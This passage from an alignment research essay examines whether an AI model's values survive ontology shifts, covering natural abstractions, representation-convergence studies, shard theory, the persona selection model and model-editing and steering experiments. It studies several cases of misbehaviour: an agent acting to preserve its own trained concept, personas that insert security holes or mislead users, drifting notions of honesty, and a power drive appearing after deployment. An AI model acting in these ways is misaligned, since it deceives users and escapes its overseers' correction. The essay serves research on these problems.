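One commenter replied that the natural-abstraction view needs only pressure to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, which nearly every learner faces. That is a fair reply about learners in general, but ordinary image classifiers face both pressures and still learned fragile concepts. A defender can say that these classifiers are too narrow to count. The views would then differ on what happens as models become more general without an added constraint like consistency across resolutions. On the natural-abstraction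 view, finding a toaster-like apple should get steadily harder. The same commenter guessed that "good" as humans know it is not a natural abstraction, so someone can be sympathetic to the general hypothesis without accepting davidad's claim.

### Does the observer choose the concepts?

*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and argues that shared concepts come almost entirely from similarities between the observers. In its cleanest example, a game, an agent moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid and flips pixels between black and white. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores points for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white pixels around the rim. Both must use short programs, so neither can memorise what to do for every pixel. The first agent should end up with the concepts "top half" and "bottom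 half", and the second with "middle" and "rim", although they see the same grid through the same sensors.

Wentworth replied in the comments that agents need to share most of their environment, but not their goals or constraints. He called a lack of convergence across different goals and constraints "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward general-purpose ability and the agents achieve it. A narrow agent may use only some of the natural concepts, and the pixel agents are extremely narrow. This reply is reasonable, but somebody could use it to excuse any failure by declaring the model too narrow afterwards, so experimenters would have to set the required level of ability in advance.

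Another commenter proposed putting both agents on the same board. Each would then need the other's concepts to predict its moves. Human moral concepts similarly help language models predict people, but they need not guide the models' own choices.

A more philosophical objection starts from the history of physics, where old theories seldom reduce cleanly to new ones. Galileo's law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration, while Newton's theory makes acceleration depend on height, so strictly the two contradict each other. Temperature corresponds to average kinetic energy in a thin gas of molecules, but a gas of photons, which have no mass, also has a temperature. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists group its possible states into cells whose size the laws of motion don't determine.

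The first two examples pose little problem for the theorem. It tolerates approximation, and Galileo's law is an excellent approximation near the ground. It also requires only that separate regions of a gas share a temperature and that this temperature accounts for what they have in common, so temperature need not be the same microscopic quantity everywhere. The choice of cells is a more serious problem. Wentworth and Lorell assume the agents can agree on a way to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and two very different minds might not. This should matter less for a single model before and after a shift, because a language model that reads text before retraining still reads text afterwards.

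### Comparing representations across models

The theorem is about ideal agents, so the empirical evidence comes largely from measurements of real networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable. They compared vision models with language models by giving images to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models. One of their measures, neighbour overlap, counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Both measures were higher for more capable language models.

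Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of this rise was an artefact. Wider networks get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from, which raises the best score by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, repeated the entire comparison, and counted only similarity above the shuffled level. They tested 204 pairs of models on 1,024 image–caption pairs.

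After the correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. About 1% of neighbours would coincide by chance. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute even this in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tracing the lost CKA trend to correcting a maximum over layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and the researchers could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its sign. Whether the overall geometry converges is therefore still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues,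 2026) argues that one global structure does converge, the shortest network of links that joins all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the models shared join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this mostly repeats the local result.

Koepke and colleagues reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of items unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together, which makes the test finer. On either account, models agree less about fine distinctions, and a value can depend on one, such as the difference between diamond and moissanite. Two models could agree that both stones are gemstones but still divide the gemstones differently.

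*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what they converge towards. Some recent results favour shared data and architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts on related topics clustered together in three of four models, but true synonyms in different wording did so in only one. You would expect this if the models had mainly learned which words occur together. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (a CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Models can therefore score highly without having learned any concepts. The comparison doesn't show that training makes concepts diverge, because an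 untrained network passes on much of the similarity already present in its inputs.

Even perfect scores would not show that any values had carried over. Two collectors could represent every stone identically, with a neighbour overlap of 100%, while one gathers diamonds and the other throws them away. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* similarly argues that an AI system learning human values has to connect its own goals to the shared concept, and that keeping track of "quoted human concepts" is not enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues for studying how a representation works within the whole system. The one result here that bears on action is discouraging. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that the agreement was concentrated in input processing and did not extend to the computations that turn inputs into actions, where a value would have to operate.

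These studies also compare different models at one moment, and none follows a single model through an ontology shift. They therefore provide evidence about whether a concept is likely to reappear after a shift, but hardly any about whether a preference will still be attached to it.

### Predictions for editing, retraining and new environments

The predictions about editing are derived from the natural-abstraction view. If an edit disturbs the representation of a valued concept but leaves the model's predictions about the relevant parts of the world intact, the concept should still be recoverable from the model's other internal variables, if these satisfy mediation. If the edit destroys the concept, further training on ordinary data should restore it, because good prediction requires it. The view does not imply that the preference will also return. It can also be derived from the convergent-abstraction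 hypothesis that the same concept should return if the data and architecture are the same, but may not if they differ.

Wentworth and Lorell write that a natural concept carries over to a new theory as long as the new theory makes the same predictions and explains the links between the same parts of the world. If values follow their concepts, referent tracking should stay high after retraining that redescribes the world in this way. After training on false facts, tracking should hold up best for values whose concepts rest on predictions that did not change. Both predictions about tracking are derived. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026) summarises a prediction Davidad has stated about values themselves, that some current models are aligned enough that their further reflection and improvement will more likely than not be beneficial. *Convergent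 Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the opposing worry that strong optimisation could exploit the remaining differences between a model's concept of goodness and the human one.

In his reply about the pixel game, Wentworth makes two predictions about concepts. Agents in substantially different environments may end up with different concepts, which would be little evidence against the hypothesis. Agents with different sensors should still converge, but the more their sensors differ, the more capable they need to be. Given the first prediction, the view makes no firm prediction about an agent in a world with altered physics. If researchers change only the sensors or the surroundings, referent tracking may dip at first, but it should recover more fully in more capable models. This last prediction is inferred from Wentworth's reply rather than stated in it, and it directly contradicts the fragile-values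 expectation that a shift of a given size does more harm as capability grows.

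## Co-adaptation and mechanism-based views

On the co-adaptation view, values survive a change of ontology through continued training, because the algorithm that changes a network's concepts also adjusts whatever uses them. The fragile-values and natural-abstraction views both assume instead that the value is already finished when the ontology changes. The co-adaptation view comes mainly from shard theory, a research programme that began in 2022 and studies how rewards produce values in people and neural networks.

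### Many ontologies at once

In shard theory, a *shard* is a part of a network's computation that influences decisions in certain situations because earlier rewards strengthened it in those situations. For example, a person may want pretzels when they walk past a bag of them but never think of pretzels otherwise. A trained agent has many such shards with blurred boundaries, and no single list of what it values.

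Shard theory treats ontologies in a similar way. A learner has a probability distribution over ontologies and uses whichever one suits the situation. When a student learns quantum mechanics, the distribution widens to include a new region, and the student keeps the classical picture. The distribution widens in small steps throughout learning, so existing values can usually adapt. This would also explain why people seldom suffer ontological crises, even though their ancestors never encountered anything like quantum mechanics. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, replaces its whole model in one step.

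The evidence from people is weaker than it looks. Physicists may still love their children only because they think about them in everyday terms and use quantum mechanics at work. In that case, they never had to translate that value into the new ontology. The same could be true of a language model that still makes choices using its old concepts.

A related hypothesis is that people's preferences and ontology form together in childhood, and that preferences later become harder to change. Adults who encounter a new ontology would then tend to add exceptions to their old values rather than revise them, which may explain some of the conflict between generations. If networks are similar, a change of ontology should do less harm to their values early in training than late. However, adults who move to another city or change jobs often form new loyalties quickly, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

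### How rewards could protect an old concept

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) applies shard theory to a robot meant to make many diamonds. Turner offers the scenario as a plausible story with invented details, not as a forecast. The network first learns to predict images and text and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. If diamond is a natural abstraction, this training should give the network a concept of diamond before it receives any reward.

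The trainers then reward the robot for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. The concept "diamond" separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones better than any other concept already active in the network, so the updates mostly strengthen a simple rule of moving towards a diamond when one is near. The robot knows nothing about its training at this stage, so it can't game the training.

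The tasks then become harder, with mazes and chess games that each end beside a diamond. The robot continues to learn from prediction and acquires new concepts, some of which may be alien to people. But the old diamond concept guided the choices that earned the reward, so each update reinforces that concept. A new concept could replace it only by leading to rewards that the old one misses, and few of those remain. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept. Eventually the robot understands its own training well enough to see that losing the concept would mean fewer diamonds, so it acts to preserve the concept.

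A calculation, which is not Turner's, illustrates the effect. Suppose the robot approaches an object with probability *p*, a logistic function of the weighted sum of the robot's active concepts, and that approaching earns one more unit of reward than staying put. Under a basic policy-gradient method, the average update to a new concept's weight is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.5, this product is 0.25. Once the diamond concept has raised *p* to 0.98, the product is about 0.02, so the new concept gains weight about thirteen times more slowly.

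This also makes mistakes slow to correct. Suppose the robot first formed the concept "sparkling hard stone", and the trainers later start to penalise it for approaching silicon carbide. The robot still approaches silicon carbide with a probability of 0.98, so the correction begins just as slowly. Continued rewards can keep a value attached to its old concept, but this helps referent tracking only if the old concept was the right one.

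Wentworth raised a similar problem in the comments on Turner's proposal. Trainers will sometimes reward the robot for a convincing fake. Those rewards strengthen a shard that responds to anything resembling a diamond but not the diamond shard, so the first may determine the robot's choice when the two later conflict. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with its success at predicting rewards, so a few mistakes could be enough, although he later said his objection didn't depend on the exact curve. Turner expected the effect to be roughly proportional to the share of mistakes and to leave an agent that values both diamonds and lookalikes. Researchers could test this by training several collectors with different shares of silicon carbide in the rewarded pile, then offering them choices between diamond and silicon carbide.

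Another commenter recognised the argument as a claim about ontology shifts and found it too good to be true. The argument requires early learning to constrain later learning, but very large networks may behave more like ideal Bayesian learners, which strengthen every hypothesis that fits the data instead of building on the first one that succeeds. The protection would then weaken as networks grow. A third commenter suspected that only the agent's own desire to keep its diamond concept might stop more effective, alien concepts from replacing it. If so, the concept has no protection until the agent can think about its own training.

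### When the agent reflects

An agent's ontology can also shift when it thinks about itself. Turner lists how to avoid a catastrophic ontology shift when the agent becomes much more reflective as one of the proposal's major open questions. For example, an agent might believe it is a robot in a room and then realise that it is running across a server farm. It would then be unclear what "being near diamonds" means. During training, the agent always believed it was where the robot's body was, so no reward determined whether the diamond had to be near the body or near wherever the agent believed itself to be. A desire for diamonds to exist doesn't have this problem. Turner expected further thought to resolve the question, while a commenter who liked the proposal considered it one of the two hardest.

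A reflective agent would also notice conflicts among its own drives. In Turner's story, the agent sometimes stops to look at a nearby diamond and so misses a chance to acquire a hundred distant ones. It can satisfy each of its diamond drives better by merging them into one consistent policy. Turner calls this merging a values handshake.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected in 2022 that the result of this process is very hard to predict. Training on tasks that require intelligence also reinforces drives such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and rewarding an agent for diamonds can also create drives for glitter or for stones cut in a certain style. Which drives survive depends on how the agent resolves conflicts between them. Soares noted that people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency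 could decide to care more about distant people or less about those nearby. The stronger feeling doesn't always survive reflection. A person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may end up keeping only the unease.

An edit Turner added in December 2022 partly addresses this objection. In it, Turner explains that diamonds need only be one of the things the agent ends up valuing. The story is not about an agent that cares only about maximising diamonds, which Turner considers extremely hard to build. Turner also argued in the comments that the more drives take part in the bargaining, the more likely it is that at least one of them is what the trainers wanted.

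Shard theory also describes the bargaining. Someone who adopts utilitarianism to choose between charities can check it against older values, such as not stealing. If they conflict, the person can amend the new principle, restrict it to charity or reject it. Older values therefore have an advantage, but the theory still doesn't predict which of them will survive.

Soares objects that the outcome is unpredictable, which doesn't mean that the intended value usually loses. If he is right, copies of the same model should often settle on different values when they reflect under slightly different prompts. If the copies nearly always agreed, his objection would be much weaker.

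Reflection could change a value even when the agent learns nothing new about the world. A participant in a debate about *value systematization*, or reworking scattered values into simpler and more general ones, described how this could happen. Suppose an agent cares that a particular gear keeps turning, and knows that this gear drives a piston. After considering the whole machine, it instead cares about whichever gear drives the piston, and would accept a replacement. The participant considered this a real change of value, which could happen because the new value is simpler. For example, "this particular gear" is hard to define if the gear repairs itself by continually exchanging atoms.

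The other participant replied that the agent had only discovered what it valued all along, because nobody had ever asked it about replacing the gear. They also doubted that a preference for simplicity is usually strong enough to override existing values, since the simplest option is to have no values.

Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, and a conditional baseline can't fully separate them, because asking the agent about a replacement may itself cause the reflection. Researchers can still separate the effect of reflection from the effect of new concepts by having one copy of a model deliberate about its values without learning anything, teaching a second copy the new ontology, and doing both with a third. If the first copy's values change, an ontology shift isn't needed to explain that change.

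### Four ways to store a value

Turner's argument assumes that the preference takes its input from a concept of diamond. On the mechanism-based view, researchers have to check assumptions like this before they can predict what a shift will do. A model could store a value in at least four ways. The predictions below are derived, and all concern the diamond collector's discovery of silicon carbide.

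The value could be a *readout of surface cues*, meaning the preference depends directly on sparkle and hardness. Lessons in gemmology would change what the collector says about the stones but not which ones it picks up. It would collect both kinds and might leave behind a diamond covered in mud.

If the preference is a *readout of a concept*, it depends on the network's internal representation of diamond, so the result depends on how the network learns the distinction. If training narrows that representation to the carbon stones, the preference narrows too, and the collector gathers only diamonds. If the old representation remains as a general category, the collector gathers both kinds. If training builds two new representations and the network stops using the old one, the preference receives no input, and the collector no longer prefers either kind.

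The model might instead have an *explicitly represented principle*, a rule that it can state and reason from, such as "bring back what the trainers mean by diamonds". After the shift, the collector has to interpret this rule, so information about the trainers' purposes should affect its choices. For example, it might accept silicon carbide if it learned that the trainers only wanted pretty stones for rings. Its choices should also get worse if it cannot reason before it picks a stone.

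The last possibility is *a character the model has learned to play*. Suppose the model predicts what an honest gem collector would do. Honest collectors who hear about fake diamonds start checking for them, so a model playing one can extend the value to a distinction the rewards never covered. But if the new gem handbooks are full of dealers who sell silicon carbide as diamond, the model may infer that it is playing one of those dealers. It would then pass off silicon carbide as diamond, and it might also lie about prices and weights, even if the handbooks never mention either.

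That would be a coherent replacement of the old values rather than decay. A decaying value would produce more scattered errors about stones and would not affect the model's honesty on other subjects. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by also testing values unrelated to stones.

A real model may combine several of these mechanisms, so a supporter of the view could explain almost any result by choosing a mechanism afterwards. A result supports the view only if researchers first identify the mechanism, for example by intervening on the model's activations, and use it to predict the shift's effect.

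### The persona account

The idea of a character has the most developed theory behind it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting text often requires a model of the people in it. Later training refines one of these characters, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The forum version of *the persona selection model* describes this training as an update on evidence. If developers train the model to give output *y* to input *x*, characters who would respond that way become more probable:

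P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, character) · P(character)

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as an update to the model's probabilities about which character the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 1% to it being a saboteur. The careful programmer would insert a certain security hole once in a thousand tasks, and the saboteur once in ten. After an ideal update on a single example of the security hole, the model would consider the two characters about equally probable.

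Research on pretraining supports part of this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that steering directions for character traits, taken from early in pretraining, still change the behaviour of the finished assistant. But a model can have a character without acting on that character's values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil values in an assistant persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. A shift could therefore leave a character intact but disrupt whatever makes the model act on its values.

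Preferences also seem to affect text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided whether the user would pose a probability problem or ask for help poisoning a city's water. It continued with "heads", which selected the probability problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" only 1% of the time. The underlying pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50% across fifty versions of the test. If the value were tied only to what the Assistant says, it shouldn't affect a sentence in the user's message.

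*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured Gemma-3-27B's preferences over the same 500 tasks with no persona prompt and with each of fifteen persona prompts. It then used six varied personas to test whether a probe for one persona's preferences works on another's. If it does, the model probably represents the personas' preferences in a similar way, and damage to that shared representation could affect all of them.

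The main criticism of the persona account is that it could explain opposite results equally well. In the discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter argued that if emergent misalignment had never appeared, supporters could have explained its absence too. They could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who know little about security, so training on it should not make a model malicious. Marks replied that the security holes in the training examples looked deliberate. Marks added that the finetuned model should be compared with the same model before finetuning, and that malicious characters should become more probable even if they remain rare.

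This reply works for the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its size, so the commenter's request for surprising advance predictions is still reasonable. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests one way to make them. If the account is right, the pretrained model should already contain the ingredients of the assistant's character, so studying that model should explain much of the assistant's behaviour. Before an ontology-shift experiment, researchers could show the pretrained model the new documents and record what kind of assistant it predicts, then compare that prediction with the finetuned model's behaviour.

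Marks and colleagues allow that post-training might also create a mechanism that switches between characters, in which case the Assistant character wouldn't explain everything. In their example, a model can play one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it may switch to the second character for those questions. This misleads the user, although neither character lies. Similarly, questions that use a new ontology might make the model switch characters, so that the original value appears lost. Researchers could check for this by repeating the questions with a prompt that restores the original character.

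*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises the objection closest to the ontology-shift problem. Pretraining data contains no examples of real superintelligence, so a model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate from a human-like character to concepts that no such character ever had. The essay predicts that the result would depend on how the model was trained and would differ from what people would value if they became more intelligent in ways they endorsed. One commenter replied that the motivations strengthened during training would mostly persist, because the model never starts predicting a superintelligence from scratch. Another noted that people who enhanced their own minds wouldn't have a superintelligent role model either.

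Neither reply explains how an old motivation would settle a question about a new concept. Stories about fake gems are common, so a character can draw on them when it learns about silicon carbide, but far fewer examples show someone deciding whether a promise binds a thousand simultaneous copies of the person who made it. Marks and colleagues recommend adding new kinds of AI character with unusual traits to the training data, including the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself.

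Heavy reinforcement learning creates a problem for the co-adaptation view as well. A commenter on the persona selection model quoted *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which training on long tasks gradually changes what a model means by "honest", until the model no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as dishonest. The value and the concept have adapted together, and the model would still describe itself as honest, but it no longer values what "honest" was meant to refer to.

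### Predictions for the three kinds of experiment

The co-adaptation view implies three predictions about editing experiments. Referent tracking should fall at first, because an edit changes a concept immediately and gives the value no training in which to adapt. The fragile-values view also predicts this drop. If training on the original rewards then resumes, the value should recover in far fewer steps than it took to learn, because most of the machinery behind it is still there. Several small edits with training in between should also do less harm than one large edit.

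In Turner's story, continued rewards during retraining keep the diamond concept in use while the world model grows. Under shard theory, existing values also usually survive gradual changes in ontology. To test this, researchers could teach the new ontology to two copies of a model and continue the original rewards for only one. If the view is right, the copy that keeps the rewards should have higher referent tracking, as long as the original concept was the intended one. The continued rewards must not involve choices between diamond and silicon carbide, because the model could then simply learn the right answers.

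Turner states that an agent governed by its diamond shard during training might be governed by a drive for power after deployment, if the new setting activates that drive more strongly. Turner's open question also leads to the prediction that a sudden change in the agent's picture of itself should harm values such as "being near diamonds" more than a desire for diamonds to exist.

The table's predictions for the mechanism-based view are all derived. The edit disrupts the collector's representation of diamond, the retraining uses invented gem handbooks, and the new environment includes silicon carbide and a page of gemmology in the prompt.

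| How the model stores the value | Edit | Retraining | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Little change | Collects both kinds | Collects both kinds |
| Concept | Preference weakens or changes | Depends on whether the old representation narrows, stays general or falls out of use | Depends on which stones activate the representation |
| Principle | Reasoning may make up for some of the damage | Depends on how the model interprets the rule | Same, and worse without time to reason |
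| Character | Other values stay the same unless the edit changes the character | Values extend sensibly, or many change together | Same, but removing the prompt should reverse the change |

The character row applies two more general predictions that Marks and colleagues do state. They expect training on a response to make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give it, and they expect documents describing the Assistant to influence its behaviour even without examples of that behaviour. The prediction about prompts comes from their claim that a conversation's context influences which version of the Assistant appears. A prompt changes that context but not the model's weights, so its effect should be reversible.

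## Experiments that edit a trained model

Editing a trained model is the easiest way to try to induce an ontology shift, because researchers can do it in minutes without new training data. But most edits change far less than an ontology.

### How an edit changes a fact or a concept

Suppose researchers want a language model to believe that moissanite is made of carbon. Some of a model's factual memory is in weight matrices that work like a lookup table. When the model reads "moissanite", one layer computes a vector *k*, called the key, and multiplies it by its weight matrix *W*. Later layers turn the result, *Wk*, into the answer "silicon carbide". The researchers search for a vector *v* that would make the model answer "carbon" instead, then change *W* so that the key for moissanite produces *v*. The smallest change that does this is

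Δ = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

ROME uses a version of this formula that also takes into account how keys are distributed in ordinary text.

The formula also determines how the edit affects other facts. The output for a second key, *k*′, changes by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*k*′/*k*ᵀ*k*. If the keys have the same length, that fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A fact whose key is perpendicular to *k* doesn't change, while one whose key has a cosine of 0.4 with *k* receives 40% of the change meant for moissanite. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaEdit restricts the change so that it has no effect on a chosen set of keys. All these methods change weights only in the edited layers, and the model still has the same concepts of carbon and silicon carbide.

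Steering and concept erasure act on a concept wherever it appears, not on one fact. Whereas steering adds a concept's direction to the activations, erasure removes whatever part of an activation lies along it. If *u* is that direction scaled to length 1, then

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Erasing a direction from a model's activations stops later layers from using it to tell cases apart. If researchers erased the direction that separates diamond from moissanite, the model would treat the two as one kind, unless it also represents the difference somewhere else. Like steering, erasure can leave the weights unchanged, in which case the effect ends when researchers stop applying it. Neither method can teach the diamond collector that its stones come in two kinds, because researchers can only find a direction for a distinction the model already makes.

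### Whether edits spread to their consequences

A real change of concepts should affect everything the model infers with them. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to single facts spread even to their nearest consequences. In one example from their benchmark, RippleEdits, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then list Prince among Carminowe's siblings, give the professions of Prince's siblings, and name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should also include Carminowe when the question uses Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson. But it should still list Tyka Nelson as his sibling and correctly name his mother.

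Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. Average accuracy after weight edits was still 38–66%. In most of the failures they examined, the model had stopped giving its old answer but gave a wrong answer or none. Larger models did better. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" also worked better, with accuracy 29 points higher than ROME's in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. This prompt is close to a conditional baseline, so its higher accuracy means the model could work out many consequences that the weight edit failed to produce.

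*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) came closer to an ontology shift by moving things into new categories. If an edit makes a cobra a kind of dog, the model should infer that it barks and plays fetch. ROME's edits to Llama-2 succeeded 78% of the time, but the properties that should have changed did so only 43% of the time. People who imagined the same changes scored 86%. Telling the model to imagine the change raised its score only to 47%, so the model's reasoning, rather than the weight edit, probably caused most of the gap.

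TAXI adds a cobra to the category "dog" without changing what a dog is. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test that changes a category's definition and checks whether the model still includes its old members. After an edit that redefines "publisher", the model should no longer classify Victoria University Press as one. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that ROME mostly changed the definition without changing which things the model put in the category. These edits also damaged general abilities faster than edits to facts did. A collector edited in this way might recite a new definition of diamond but keep collecting the same stones, and a researcher could mistake that behavior for a robust value.

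Newer methods have the same weakness. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects. Models edited with AlphaEdit always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but they answered only 21% of questions about the edit's logical consequences correctly. They never answered correctly when a question referred to the subject indirectly, like the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records. This is probably because an edit keyed to "Prince" has little effect when the question doesn't name him.

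Huang, Liu and colleagues compared five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Facts whose keys were close to the edited fact's key were disturbed more, as one would expect from the formula for Δ.

Even these scores may overstate how well the edits worked. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of the RippleEdits questions about consequences appear word for word in the edit, so a model can answer them by copying. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated questions. A model that had learned the new fact should seldom give the edited answer to these questions. The paper concluded that most of the apparent success came from shortcuts.

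If fewer than half of an edit's factual consequences take hold, a preference may fail to update for the same reason that the facts did. The fragile-values view predicts that the preference will update less reliably than the facts, so researchers need to measure both after the same edit.

### Editing moral judgments

Few studies edit a fact or concept that a value depends on and then test whether the value changes. For example, a researcher could edit a model to believe that lobsters can't feel pain, then ask it whether boiling them alive is wrong. The closest published studies edit the moral judgment itself.

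*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) contains more than 1,200 edits that replace a common judgment of an action with an unusual one, such as that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". In GPT-2 XL, an early language model, ROME made the new judgment the model's top prediction almost every time. But the judgment carried over only 27% of the time when the description of the action was reworded, compared with 79% when only the linking verb changed. Ripa and Davies attribute the difference to ROME attaching the edit to the words that describe the action. ROME therefore seems to have changed which word follows a phrase more than it changed the model's judgment of cheating. With LoRA, a kind of finetuning that trains small added matrices, the new judgment carried over 86% and 93% of the time on the same two tests.

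Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much broader effects. They edited an action or a moral judgment in one scenario, then measured how accurately the model judged other scenarios from a collection of 1,001. A single edit could shift its accuracy on many of them. Judgments about justice and virtue were the most sensitive, and those about duty were more stable.

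These findings are compatible because *CounterMoral* checks whether one particular judgment carries over, while the other study checks whether moral answers in general get better or worse. Installing a single bad judgment might make a model play a worse character, as in emergent misalignment, or it might damage the model, which could explain a fall in moral accuracy but not a rise.

Neither study can show whether a value follows its concept, because both edited the value directly.

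### Steering models towards claims of consciousness

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) came closer by changing how models describe themselves and then measuring the models' other beliefs and values. They studied the assistant-finetuned versions of three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The results concern what the models report and don't depend on whether any of them is conscious.

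Kim and colleagues derived the steering direction from 2,472 written exchanges in which an AI either affirms or denies being conscious. They took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of exchange and added it at one layer while the model answered questions such as to what extent the ocean has consciousness or a car has free will. The table gives average ratings across the three models, on a scale from 0 to 10, and average ratings from 500 people in the United States.

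| Subject of the questions | Before steering | After steering | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | – |

Steering brought the models closer to people only in their ratings of animals. The unsteered models nearly matched people on chatbots, technology and natural things other than animals, while the steered models rated these more than four points higher than people did. These figures are averages across models that differed widely before steering. Llama initially rated chatbots at 5.65 and Gemma-2-9B rated them at 0.83, but both rated them at about 7 after steering.

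Kim and colleagues also gave the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Steering reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's distribution of answers and the human one by 0.83 on average, with reductions in all five areas: religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models' average score for belief in life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53, compared with +0.61 for people. Their average score for sense of control over their lives rose from +0.10 to +0.46, compared with +0.54 for people. A separate condition that weakened the models' safety training moved most answers in the same direction.

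The improvement in "values" was measured with only five questions, which cover very little of morality. Four are about self-sacrificing love, such as whether respondents would rather suffer than let the person they love suffer. The fifth is about whether they would accept a relative marrying someone of a different religion. None is about honesty, fairness or harm to strangers.

Kim and colleagues report in the main text that steering did not affect theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, but their supplementary results are less clear. Steering lowered accuracy on one theory-of-mind test, HI-ToM, from 40.5% to about 34%, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. The drop on the other test was smaller and could have been chance. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 2.1 points, but they had chosen steering strengths that kept this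 loss within four points.

They also chose the layer and strength partly by how much these changed the models' self-reported consciousness, so the size of the rise from 2.17 to 7.04 is partly a result of that choice. Changes in other beliefs are more informative because nobody selected for them.

Those changes leave the answers strangely uniform. Kim and colleagues asked whether thirteen supernatural or disputed things exist, on a scale where 0 means "definitely does not" and 3 means "definitely does". Before steering, the average answers ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. Adding the published changes to these baselines puts all thirteen averages between 2.05 and 2.16 after steering, or about "probably does exist". The ratings of minds also all ended near 7. This looks more like a tendency to give the same fairly positive answer to any question than a richer view of minds.

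The survey measure has a similar problem. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, while a model says yes only 1% of the time. If steering made the model answer yes or no at random, with equal probability, the divergence would fall from 3.19 to 0.19, although the model would have no view on the question. A tendency to agree could explain why the models came to favour life after death, though random answering could not. Some of the survey's statements are optimistic and others pessimistic, so comparing the two groups would help to rule out a tendency to agree.

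### What each view can make of the result

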